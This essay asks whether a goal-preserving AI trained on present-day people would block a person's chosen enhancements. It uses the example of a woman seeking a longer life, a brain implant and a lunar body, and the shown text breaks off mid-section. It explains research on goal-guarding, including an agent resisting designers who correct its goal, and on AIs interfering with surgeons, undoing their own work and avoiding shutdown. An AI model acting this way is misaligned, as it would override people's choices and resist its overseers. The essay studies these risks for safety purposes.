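# Whether goal-preserving AI would block endorsed human enhancement and changes to human nature

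## What is the worry, and which changes to people does it concern?

Human enhancement means changing a person's body, mind or lifespan beyond the usual human range. Some forms already exist, such as the drugs athletes take for endurance, while others, such as a healthy life of 150 years, are still proposals. Philosophers dispute whether people should make such changes, and Giubilini and Sanyal (2015) observe in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement* that the dispute has grown quickly since the turn of the century. Artificial intelligence complicates the dispute because powerful AI systems may one day supply or withhold the means of enhancement, and their information about people comes from people as they are now.

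A goal-preserving AI is one whose goal keeps the meaning it had in training, including its concept of a human, while the AI's model of the world improves. Designers have good reason to want this, because an AI whose job is to make people happy should not start counting contented robots as people when it learns more. But every person in the training data had an unmodified body and brain, and nobody on record has reached the age of 123. The worry is that if those facts are part of the goal's concept of a human, the AI may judge that a person who chooses to change her body, brain or lifespan is coming to harm, and may stop her or refuse to help her.

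### A person with three requests

Suppose that Joan, who is 40, healthy and well informed, asks for three things. She wants a treatment that would keep her in good health until 150. She wants a brain implant that would give her a talent for mathematics and also a taste for it, which she now lacks. And because she hopes to settle on the Moon, she wants a body with bones that stay dense in low gravity and a heart and sense of balance suited to it. These are examples of changes to lifespan, cognition and form. Limits on all three are among the basic human limits that the philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes people will overcome. In *Transhumanist Values*, he calls seven or eight decades of life "paltry" (Bostrom, 2003).

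The three requests would raise different problems for an AI. For eighty years, the lifespan treatment only keeps Joan in very good shape for her age, and after that she becomes older than anyone on record. The lunar body is unusual from the first day. The implant is harder to classify. Any training set includes many people who are good at mathematics, but none who became good at it through a device, so whether Joan has left the human range depends on whether the AI considers her ability or her hardware. The implant also changes what she wants, which the other two changes are not intended to do.

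### Two things called goal preservation

In most writing on AI safety, "goal preservation" means an AI's tendency to keep its own goal from changing, rather than the design just described. Goal-guarding is a clearer name for this tendency. The classic argument for it comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference, considers systems that can rewrite their own software. Such a system judges each possible rewrite by its present goal, since it has no other standard. A rewrite that changed the goal would direct all the system's later actions toward some other end, which is almost always a bad outcome by the present goal.

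In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a malicious arsonist who gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The altered agent would work against its old goal, not just neglect it. He allowed three odd exceptions, none of which has much to do with Joan: a goal that refers to its own stored copy, a goal so bulky that the agent gains by deleting parts it expects never to use, and an agent that openly adds a desire for retribution to deter enemies.

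Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems and found that it needs conditions. Everything depends on how the agent values an action. An agent that they call realistic gives an action $a$ at time $t$ the value

$$Q_t(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history of actions and observations up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The utility function $u_t$, which scores histories, is the agent's goal when it chooses. The expectation takes into account that the modified agent will be the one acting after a modification.

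Replacing $u_t$ with $u_{k+1}$, the goal that the agent will have when each step arrives, gives what Everitt and colleagues call a hedonistic agent. This agent does best by adopting a goal that any outcome satisfies. They imagine a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic agent would not, because its future self would then stop trying to win at chess, and its present goal rewards winning. A third type, the ignorant agent, overlooks how modifications affect its later choices and may therefore ruin its goal by accident. Goal-guarding follows only for the realistic agent. If it starts with an optimal policy, every later policy that it gives itself will perform just as well by the original goal.

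The proof assumes an agent that never makes a suboptimal choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) dropped that assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by an amount ε, then after $t$ steps of possible self-modification it may lose as much as ε/γ^(t−1), up to everything it could have attained. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound reaches total loss after a little over 900 steps. This is a worst case, not a forecast, but it shows that real systems might preserve their goals much less well than ideal ones.

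Another of their results is more relevant to Joan. If an agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, its loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ) and does not grow with time. But the agent has no reason of its own to correct the mistake, so it keeps doing what is best by the goal it has.

An AI can guard its goal whatever the goal contains, but the worry about enhancement depends on the contents. Suppose trainers reward a medical AI when patients are well and content, and penalise it when they are sick and miserable. Every patient, sick or well, lives under Earth's gravity, thinks with an unaided brain and dies before 123. Because these features never vary, the reward does not refer to them, and the training gives no evidence of whether they matter. Designers may still make the AI keep such features stable, for instance by adding a term to the reward that favours worlds resembling the training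 data. A feature that never varied in training and that the AI is designed to keep stable is a preserved background feature.

Joan's difficulty becomes lasting when an AI both holds human features fixed and guards its goal. If the AI's goal were instead to help people live as they choose, guarding that goal more firmly would make her plans safer. If the AI held human features fixed but did not guard its goal, it would refuse Joan, but she could complain and the programmers could widen the definition of a human. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the initial goal is misspecified and the designers try to change it, a realistic agent will resist. They say this in a closing discussion without proving it, because their model covers only changes that an agent makes to itself. They add that a realistic agent whose goal is supposed to change as it learns about human values would want to turn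 itself into an agent that no longer learns.

So an AI that began with too narrow an idea of a human being would have reason to keep that idea, even after its makers decided it was too narrow. Everitt and colleagues concede that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad".

No existing AI has the power that the worry assumes. If a chatbot declined to discuss life extension, Joan could ask another chatbot or a doctor. To prevent the change, an AI would need enough control over medicine or manufacturing to stop Joan, her surgeon and whoever makes the implant. The theorems also assume an idealised agent that can modify itself in any way at any time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates what an agent could do.

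### Where treatment ends and enhancement begins

Hardly anyone who writes about enhancement objects to healing the sick, so a good deal depends on where healing stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) gives the standard definition of enhancements as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. This is slightly too wide for the present question, which concerns changes that take someone out of the usual range. By the standard definition, a doctor who gives growth hormone to a short but healthy child is enhancing the child, even if the child only reaches average height, which is nothing new to an AI that learned from ordinary people.

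Whether a technology counts as an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive edge. Philosophers disagree about how to separate the two uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three approaches, and Joan's requests raise problems for all of them.

One approach defines treatment as whatever the medical professions' standards of care endorse. But doctors have a long history of classifying new problems as medical, so the answer Joan got would depend on when she asked.

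A firmer approach is to define treatment and enhancement by normal function. Treatment brings people up to what others of similar age and gender can do, and anything above that is enhancement. Good health at age 140 is then clearly enhancement. But vaccines may be too, since one way to prevent disease is to raise the body's resistance above the normal level. The definition also has odd consequences for disabled people. For example, a powered wheelchair would count as an enhancement if it could go farther than someone on foot could before tiring.

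The usual way to avoid classing vaccines as enhancement is to define enhancement by the problem an intervention addresses, not the level of function it produces. Treatment addresses a diagnosable disease or disability, while enhancement alters a healthy trait. Growth hormone is therefore treatment for a child with a diagnosed deficiency but enhancement for a child with normal levels. This distinction is weak because new diagnoses are easy to create. Ageing makes the line even harder to draw, because a drug approved for a neurological disease will also appeal to anyone whose memory is fading with age.

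This disease-based approach does not clearly separate Joan's requests from treatment. Her long life might consist entirely of treatments for diagnosable diseases, such as heart failure at 85, cancer at 100 and dementia at 115. Together these would let her live longer than anyone ever has. Bone loss in low gravity is a medical problem, so stronger bones for the Moon could count as prevention, as a vaccine does. Surgeons might first use the implant to treat stroke patients who can no longer do sums. An AI told to allow treatment and block enhancement would have no agreed line to apply.

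### Endorsement, morphological freedom and human nature

The worry concerns endorsed enhancement, meaning enhancement the person wants on informed reflection. Bostrom makes this more precise with a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something has value for a person exactly when she would want to want it if she were perfectly acquainted with it and deliberating as clearly as possible. Joan does not want to spend her evenings on number theory, but she may want to want it. She also has to weigh the drawbacks of each change. A longer life might bring a longer period of frailty, which is why her request specifies good health. There is disagreement about whether she should endorse a change beforehand, afterward, or both. The question is especially difficult for the implant, because it would create the taste she would later use to judge it.

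Transhumanism is the movement that promotes such changes. Bostrom describes it as favouring the use of technology to extend healthy life and increase people's intellectual, physical and emotional capacities, in the hope that they may eventually become posthuman, with capacities vastly greater than any present human has. Transhumanists often appeal to morphological freedom, the claimed right to modify one's own body and mind or to refuse to. Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* (2013) presents it as an extension of the right to one's body. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* uses the term for broad discretion over which enhancement technologies to apply to oneself. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, an introduction from the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, instead uses it for posthumans' physical ability to vary their form.

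Human nature is the least settled of these terms. It refers to the traits that are typical of human beings or essential to them, and accounts differ over which traits those are and whether there are any. Some of the confusion comes from the word "human", which can mean a member of the species *Homo sapiens* or, in a moral sense, a being with rights and duties whom others must respect. Joan at 150 would still be human in both senses, but she would fall outside the range of people in the training data. A goal-preserving AI could treat her as a departure from humanity for that reason alone, without relying on any philosopher's account of human nature.

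### What the two sides hold

Giubilini and Sanyal sort the enhancement debate into permissive, restrictive and conservative positions. Those who hold permissive and conservative positions disagree most sharply over goal-preserving AI.

Transhumanists regard human nature as unfinished. Bostrom calls it a "half-baked beginning" and wants everyone who wishes to go further to have the means to do so soon, since by his count 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance. He accepts that this exploration must not do unacceptable damage to society or put humanity's survival at risk. From this standpoint, an AI that classed Joan's long life, new talent or lunar body as damage would be replacing her judgement about her own life with the averages of its training data. If it also protected its goal from change, it might deny the same choice to everyone born after her.

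Conservatives about human nature reply that a recognisable humanity is worth protecting. Porter describes bioconservatives' worry that the transhumanist project is radical and may open a break between the human and the posthuman. Other critics fear that enhancement would estrange people from themselves and their communities, or weaken their solidarity with those who decline it. For these critics, Joan's decision also affects the people she leaves behind, who have a stake in the kind of life they used to share with her. Some conservatives might welcome an AI that kept ordinary human life much as it is, while others, equally convinced that humanity deserves protection, might not want a machine to enforce it.

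## How would an AI trained on present-day humans treat a person who had changed?

An AI could class Joan's plans as harm even if nobody disapproved of them, because it learned about people from those who had made no such changes and because its designers rewarded it for keeping the world familiar. Stuart Armstrong, a former senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this kind of reward as a safety measure. He discusses the thinking behind it in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, recorded after he moved to the company Aligned AI.

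### How a concept comes apart

Armstrong writes a model of the world as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the AI tracks, such as a patient's age, mood and blood pressure. E is the set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Q is a probability distribution over those combinations, which gives, for example, the chance that an 80-year-old patient has good hearing.

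A refinement is a new model that covers everything the old one did and improves on it, often by adding features. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and quantity, and treats all gases alike. A more accurate law also accounts for the space each gas's molecules take up, so one situation in the old model ("a litre of gas at room temperature") becomes several in the new one. A function q maps each detailed situation back to the old model by dropping the extra detail.

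A reward defined on the old model needs a counterpart on the new one. Armstrong's condition is that the new reward R\* must agree with the old reward R wherever the old model applied:

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

Many different rewards can meet this condition. Suppose an AI learns to count one kind of object in a warehouse where everything is either a smooth red cube or a furry blue egg. Counting red things, counting cubes and counting smooth things all give the same total. So does the number of cubes plus the number of smooth things minus the number of red things, although that formula penalizes redness. The differences don't matter until a furry red cube arrives, when the rewards no longer all give the same total and the reward is said to have splintered.

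Armstrong considers only candidates that are simple to state. Otherwise every reward would splinter, because an AI could always construct a rule such as "count every red thing except that one". Even with this restriction, splintering is a matter of degree, and new features don't always cause it. If the AI discovers that the eggs glow in the dark and the cubes don't, and this holds for every object it will ever meet, all the simple candidates still agree.

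The concept of a human could splinter too. In the medical AI's training data, feeling pain and making plans always occur together with an unaided brain. Joan's implant would separate these traits, as the new object in the warehouse separated redness from smoothness. She would still feel pain and make plans, but her brain would no longer be unaided.

Medicine has already been through one such change, in its definition of death. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, point out that people before the twentieth century defined death as the stopping of the heart. A police AI that kept this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and would have to revise the definition again if they learned to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues use the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept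 to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Their example is close to Joan's case because a transplant patient also has an altered body, and an AI that enforced the old concept would stop the operation that saves him.

The order in which an AI learns things can keep it from noticing a splinter. Suppose the medical AI at first tracks only how people behave. It meets some people with implants, finds that they behave like everyone else and counts them as human. When it later learns about brain hardware, it still counts them as human because its latest model already did. But if it went back to its original training data with the new feature, it would find that "human" could have referred to either the behaviour or the unaided brain. Armstrong wants AIs to compare against the original training data every time. This is safer against gradual drift, but it also means that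 an AI would keep reopening the question of whether Joan is human, however much experience it had with people like her.

### A reward for being typical

Armstrong wants to hold background features fixed for a reason unrelated to enhancement. Suppose engineers train an AI to distinguish happy humans from sad ones and to produce more happy ones. Neither group includes robots, so the reward the AI learns doesn't distinguish humans from robots. If the AI became powerful enough, it could replace everyone with cheerful humanoid robots and still receive a high reward.

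His remedy is a second reward that depends on how probable a situation is according to the model from training:

$$R_M(e) = \log Q(e)$$

The logarithm of a probability is zero when an outcome is certain and becomes more negative as the outcome gets rarer. With natural logarithms, each tenfold drop in probability lowers the logarithm by about 2.3. This kind of term is a regulariser, which pulls outcomes back towards a reference point, here the training data.

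Armstrong then joins the typicality term to the trained reward, $R_\tau$. His main version multiplies them:

$$\left(\max R_\tau - R_\tau(e)\right) \times \log Q(e)$$

Here $\max R_\tau$ is the highest reward found in training. The bracket measures how far a situation falls short of that maximum, and the shortfall counts for more in rarer situations. The best score within the training range is therefore zero. Armstrong also allows the designer to combine the two by addition, with a constant α setting the weight of the second term. The simplest sum is $R_\tau + \alpha \log Q$.

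Taylor and colleagues (2016) had already listed as an open problem how to train a classifier to form useful concepts that exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases. Joan would be an edge case to an AI trained on ordinary patients.

### Joan's long life in numbers

Suppose the trained reward measures how well someone's life goes on a scale from 0 to 10. An ordinary life scores 6 and has a probability of 0.02 in the AI's model. A healthy life to 150 scores 9 but has a probability of one in a million. The table also includes a slightly worse long life and the contented robots. Both have the same probability as the healthy life to 150 because neither appears in the model's training data. All the numbers are invented, and α is 1.

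| Outcome | Probability Q | Trained reward R | Sum: R + log Q | Product: (10 − R) × log Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 0.02 | 6 | 2.1 | −15.6 |
| Life to 150 | 0.000001 | 9 | −4.8 | −13.8 |
| Life to 150, less good | 0.000001 | 8 | −5.8 | −27.6 |
| Replacement by robots | 0.000001 | 10 | −3.8 | 0 |

An AI that used the sum would reject Joan's treatment, because −4.8 is worse than 2.1, but one that used the product would accept it, because −13.8 is slightly better than −15.6. With the product, the AI would reject the treatment if the reward for the long life were below about 8.9 instead of 9, and at 8 it would do so by a wide margin. With the sum, it would reject any life to 150, because even the maximum reward of 10 gives only −3.8.

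The weight α matters as much as the form of the expression. If the designer reduced α below about 0.3, an AI using the sum would accept the long life at a reward of 9. Armstrong's own expression for the sum, as written, adds α times the whole product instead of α times log Q. With α at 1, that gives −9.6 for the ordinary life and −4.8 for the long one, so Joan gets her treatment. Someone could choose among these formulas for engineering convenience without considering whether a long life is good for the person who lives it.

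The product has a more serious defect, shown in the last row. When the robots earn the maximum reward, the bracket is zero and the typicality penalty disappears, so replacing everyone with robots gets the best score in the table. If some outcome earned more than the training maximum, the bracket would become negative and the penalty would turn into a bonus. A life to 150 with a reward of 11 would score +13.8, and more if it were rarer. A designer could remove the bonus by capping the reward at 10, but the robots would still avoid the penalty.

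The sum blocks both the robots and Joan's long life because both are rare. Log Q measures only how rare an outcome is, not whether anyone is still alive to enjoy it or whether Joan asked for it. In the table, the robots have the same probability as Joan's long life and a higher trained reward, so any weight that rejects them also rejects her long life. If the model gave the robots a probability of one in a billion, a weight between roughly 0.24 and 0.30 would reject them and allow her long life. Her treatment would then depend on an AI's estimates of the probabilities of two things that have never happened.

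Those estimates depend on how the AI groups cases. Since nobody has lived to 150, a model that only counted past lives would give that outcome a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Armstrong suggests limiting the size of the penalty and grouping similar situations. If the AI put all healthy lives beyond 100 into one group with a probability of 0.002, Joan's long life would score 2.8 under the sum and beat the ordinary one.

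The AI's response to her other requests depends just as much on how it describes them. With the implant, she resembles many people in the training data if the AI records mathematical ability but not what produces it, and none of them if it records the hardware. The lunar body changes her bones, heart and balance together. If the AI treated these as three independent changes, each with a probability of one in a thousand, it would apply three penalties of 6.9, for a total of 20.7. The total would be only 6.9 if it treated them as one adaptation with that probability.

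A reward for typicality also protects things that nobody values. In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, an outline for a research project, Armstrong expects an agent that learns what to preserve from what usually happens to be far too cautious at first. One of his examples is an AI surgeon so skilled that its patients would wake up with little pain. Patients normally hurt after an operation, so the AI might injure them to keep their pain at the usual level. Frailty and death in old age are also typical, so the penalty falls on a treatment for both.

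### If more people changed

The calculation so far assumes that Q stays as it was at the end of training, so Joan's long life lowers the sum by 13.8 points no matter how many people have already had the treatment. Even if half of humanity lived to 150, the AI would still treat each of those lives as a one-in-a-million event. If the AI also tried to preserve its goal, it would have a reason to resist programmers who tried to update Q.

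Franklin and colleagues think that extending concepts well requires continual learning, which means retraining a system on new data while it is in use. An AI that updated Q this way would become more lenient as long lives became more common. With the same invented rewards, and ordinary lives still at 0.02, the sum would come out in favour of the treatment once about one life in a thousand lasted to 150.

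However, updating would help Joan only if the treatment became common somewhere outside the AI's control, or before the AI became powerful. If the AI had enough control over medicine to stop the first few thousand people from getting the treatment, long lives would stay rare and Q would never rise.

Updating could also turn the penalty against people who chose to stay as they were. Suppose long lives became the norm, with a probability of 0.02, and the probability of an ordinary life fell to one in a million. The sum would then be 5.1 for a long life and −7.8 for an ordinary one. This AI would have an incentive to press the last unmodified people to change, which would infringe their morphological freedom. Conservatives about human nature would have even more reason to object to this than transhumanists would.

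The protection against robots would weaken in the same way. If an AI learned what counts as normal from the current world, and could also change that world, it could make robots typical by building enough of them. A frozen Q prevents this, but it does so by fixing the definition of normal human life at the date training ended.

### Letting some features vary

Armstrong considers the formula, as it stands, almost certainly too restrictive to be useful, and he acknowledges that it would penalise humans who lack features that everyone in the training set shared. If time is one of the features, every moment after training is atypical, so the AI can't do anything without a penalty. To address these problems, he proposes preserving background features only partially.

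One way to do this is to add labelled examples. If the trainers include robots and mark them as bad outcomes, the trained reward will reflect the difference between robots and humans, and the AI will need the typicality term less. The same method could help Joan if trainers included people with altered bodies and marked their lives as good. They could start with people who have pacemakers, artificial hips or cochlear implants. But nobody has lived to 150, so trainers would have to invent that example, and the label would reflect their own opinion of longevity.

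Designers can also let a feature go beyond its usual values without penalty, as Armstrong does with time. If they did the same with age, the AI would assess Joan at 150 on everything else about her life, such as her health and friendships. If that combination of features had the ordinary probability of 0.02, her long life would score 5.1 under the sum instead of −4.8.

The remaining repair is to teach the AI to distinguish features that used to go together. Armstrong's example is a medical AI that has learned from typical healthy people, who have both good digestion and normal brain activity. Its designers could supply examples that distinguish the two and direct the AI to protect the brain activity. For the lunar body, they might distinguish the ability to move without pain from the bone density usual on Earth.

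Armstrong warns that every extra degree of freedom creates more ways for the AI to go wrong. For example, to allow the implant Joan requests, designers might let the AI disregard whether a mind runs on living tissue, but living tissue is one of the features that distinguish her from a robot. The designers would have to allow some artificial parts while still protecting whatever makes her a person, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

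### What experiments show about these repairs

The best evidence that variety in training helps comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents ran past it to the end of the level because they had learned to go right. This happened less often as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels.

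Even a little variation in training may be enough for a goal to carry over to new cases. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the game CoinRun with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins placed anywhere. By analogy, a training set with some centenarians and some people with implants might teach an AI not to care about age or hardware in general. But the CoinRun agent was rewarded for the coin wherever it was, and nobody disputes that getting the coin is the goal. In Joan's case, the two sides disagree about whether the AI should reward the new outcome.

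Another approach is to have the AI notice the ambiguity itself. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 levels of the game *CoinRun* with the coin in new places and no reward. Their algorithm then produced two hypotheses about the goal, either reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could pick the correct one by looking at a pair of images. After further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a policy of always moving right.

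The result shows that an AI can sometimes find the intended meaning among its candidates, though the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test covered only one simple game. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong argues that finding the right candidate is harder than choosing it. He adds that which features an AI treats as separable depends on the unlabelled data it encounters. An AI that had never encountered anyone like Joan might therefore fail to form a concept of a human that included her.

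Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent that asked nobody and maximised the average of the two hypotheses. It got the coin 65.4% of the time. Averaging works fairly well in CoinRun because an agent can fetch the coin and then run to the right, but Joan can't have the lunar body and keep the old one. Suppose her new life scores 2 under a candidate concept that covers only unmodified people and 9 under one that covers anyone with a human mind, while her present life scores 6 under both. The change averages 5.5, so the AI leaves her as she is. A more cautious AI that compared the lowest scores would also reject the change, because 2 is less than 6. Armstrong accepts that mixing interpretations works badly when they are directly opposed.

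*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives a reason to include changed people from the start of training. Brown and Young trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one goal and others with a second goal after the first. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in more than 250 new environments. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and shape generally influenced them more than colour, although the reward did not favour shape. Agents trained on a second goal kept some preference for features of the first. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's new feature much less.

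If a medical AI learned as these agents did, a late round of training on people with implants might not remove its earlier preference for unaided brains. Human beings are very different from coloured shapes, and a medical AI would learn by different methods. Still, the agents picked up preferences that their rewards did not require, and later training did not simply overwrite them.

### Who would choose the features?

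All of these repairs require someone to decide which differences between Joan and other people are unimportant. Armstrong says in the interview that even the number of interpretations an AI considers reflects a human judgement about which features matter. His example is a training set of pictures that each show two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve in a digit could be a separate feature.

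Programmers can make such judgements without noticing. Armstrong imagines a programmer who tells a filter that list articles are likely to be clickbait. Clickbait means material that holds people's attention without doing them good, so the rule contains a view of what is good for people, even though it looks like a fact about articles. Similarly, a programmer might cap age at 120 because the medical records stop near there. This would rule against Joan's lifespan treatment, though the programmer may have been thinking only about tidy data.

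A transhumanist would let lifespan, cognition and bodily form vary from the start. A conservative might allow variation only in the traits doctors need to change to treat disease. Training data from ordinary people couldn't settle which list of traits is right, however much there is, because the lists differ only over people who aren't in the data. The AI could postpone the decision by asking a person whenever the concept splinters, but somebody would still have to choose whether it asked Joan, her doctor or the company that built it. Armstrong regards asking humans as a stopgap for current systems, and one that will eventually stop working.

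He is more hopeful about extending moral concepts than these difficulties might suggest. One of his favourite examples is how the declaration that "all men are created equal" led to votes for women, which went far beyond what its authors intended. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend, he says, because there is a relatively clear line between humans and everything else. If Neanderthals still lived in large numbers, the line would be harder to draw. He mentions two possible responses to such cases, drawing the boundary widely or not creating or allowing them. With a wide boundary, the AI would still regard Joan as a human being after her changes, while the second response would prevent her from making them.

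## Would it refuse to help, or stop people from changing themselves?

An AI that counted Joan's lunar body as damage could refuse to operate, and she could then go to human surgeons. Or it could stop the surgeons as well, for instance by locking the operating theatre or cancelling the order for her new bones. Which it did would depend largely on what its penalty counts.

### Penalties on the world and penalties on the AI's own effects

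Suppose an AI loses 10 points whenever somebody has a body outside the usual human range, no matter who caused it. If surgeons are about to give Joan such a body, the AI loses 10 points by doing nothing and avoids the loss by stopping them. Its designers could instead penalize it only for differences from what would have happened if it had done nothing. The AI then loses no points by leaving the surgeons alone, but loses 10 by stopping them, because Joan ends up with a different body from the one she would have had.

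| Situation | What the AI does | Penalty on the state of the world | Penalty on the AI's own effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons will operate | Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Surgeons will operate | Stops them | 0 | 10 |
| Only the AI can operate | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI can operate | Operates | 10 | 10 |

Both penalties make the AI reluctant to operate, but only the penalty on the state of the world gives it a reason to stop other people. The typicality reward penalizes the state of the world, since it scores how unusual a situation is regardless of who caused it.

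A penalty on the AI's own effects protects Joan less if the AI controls what the surgeons need. If a single AI schedules every operating theatre, it can block her operation just by not giving her a slot. It would be scored as having refused to help, but Joan would be no better off than if it had locked the theatre door.

### Measuring change from a baseline

AI safety researchers have studied this problem in a simpler form, as the problem of side effects. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, and nobody wants to list every object it must leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a general penalty for change from the reward for the task:

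$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The AI compares the actual state with the baseline state $s'$, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the robot will go around the vase even if that takes a little longer, but it will still break eggs when someone wants an omelette.

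The simplest choice for $d$ is whether the AI could still get back to the baseline. This measure treats one broken vase the same as a hundred, so an AI surgeon that had to make some permanent change to Joan's body would have no reason to keep the change small. Krakovna and colleagues preferred relative reachability, which measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach and averages the results.

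For Joan, the choice of baseline matters more. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time.

### The starting state

The most obvious baseline is the world as it was when the AI began work. To test it, the researchers built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a certain square, and knocking the dish off the belt doesn't get it there any faster. With the starting state as the baseline and relative reachability as the measure, the agent knocked the dish off anyway, because eaten sushi can't be brought back and the agent would have been penalised for that loss. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

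This is interference, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines as departing from the default course of action for a purpose other than the task. The paper tests for it by setting the task reward to zero. If the agent could then score better than by following the default, it has an incentive to interfere.

Joan's surgeons, like the customer, are about to make an irreversible change, so an AI with this baseline would gain by stopping them. If Joan instead asked the AI to build the body, it would refuse unless the reward for the task outweighed the penalty. Even if it agreed, it would keep receiving the penalty for as long as she differed from her old self, so it would have a reason to change her back.

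The same baseline might favour Joan's lifespan treatment. She is 40 when the AI starts work, so having grey hair at 60 would also count as a change. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) note in *Conservative Agency* that a starting-state baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. An AI that wanted everything to stay as it was might give Joan the treatment whether or not she asked for it.

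### Inaction

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the AI had done nothing from the start. In the sushi test, agents with this baseline performed almost perfectly. They left the dish alone because the customer would have eaten it anyway. An AI with this baseline would have no reason to stop Joan's surgeons, who would have operated even if the AI had done nothing.

The AI might not have a strong reason to leave them alone, though. Relative reachability, in its usual form, penalizes only losses. If the AI stopped the operation, Joan would still have her old body and someone could build the lunar one later, so the AI might incur little or no penalty for stopping it. A small reward for some other task could then be enough to make it interfere.

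When the AI does the work itself, the inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting, in which the AI undoes its own effects to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase that would fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. With several of the measures, it took the vase off, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so keeping it whole counted as a change.

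Suppose Joan asks the AI to build her lunar body. Nobody else can do this, so in the baseline she keeps the body she has. An AI rewarded on the day of the operation could then thin her bones back to normal.

The 2020 paper suggests rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done. The AI would then earn points for as long as Joan had a working lunar body. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harms. The reward also gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since it keeps earning points after the task is finished.

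### Stepwise inaction

Turner and colleagues introduced a baseline that avoids both problems in these tests. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing at that step only. It is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, and after that the baseline includes the rescued vase. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe, whichever measure of change they used.

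An AI with this baseline would let the surgeons operate. It would also build the lunar body itself if the reward exceeded a single penalty, and it would have no reason to undo its work.

This baseline handles delayed effects poorly. When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is not yet broken, and by the time it lands, the fall is part of the baseline. Researchers deal with this by having the agent predict what would follow if it did nothing more, and penalizing it in advance for the damage. But Krakovna and colleagues show that this can leave the agent with no reason to prevent the damage. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing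 the door.

Joan's aftercare could fail in the same way. Suppose her new heart will need adjusting after a year. When the AI operates, it is penalized for the heart trouble expected later. A year later, that trouble is what happens if the AI does nothing, so leaving it untreated adds no further penalty. If the AI's measure counts all changes, treating her would add a second penalty.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car does not count against it. Similarly, if an AI were running Joan's heart-lung machine during the operation, doing nothing would kill her, so a badly fitted bone would look harmless by comparison.

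None of these baselines settles which changes are worth preventing. The sushi and the vase are both on conveyor belts and about to be lost for good. The researchers treat saving the sushi as interference and saving the vase as the agent's job because they know the customer wants to eat and someone wants the vase. A transhumanist would say that blocking Joan's operation is interference, like saving the sushi, while a conservative might say that her present body should be protected, like the vase.

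### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues call their own method attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

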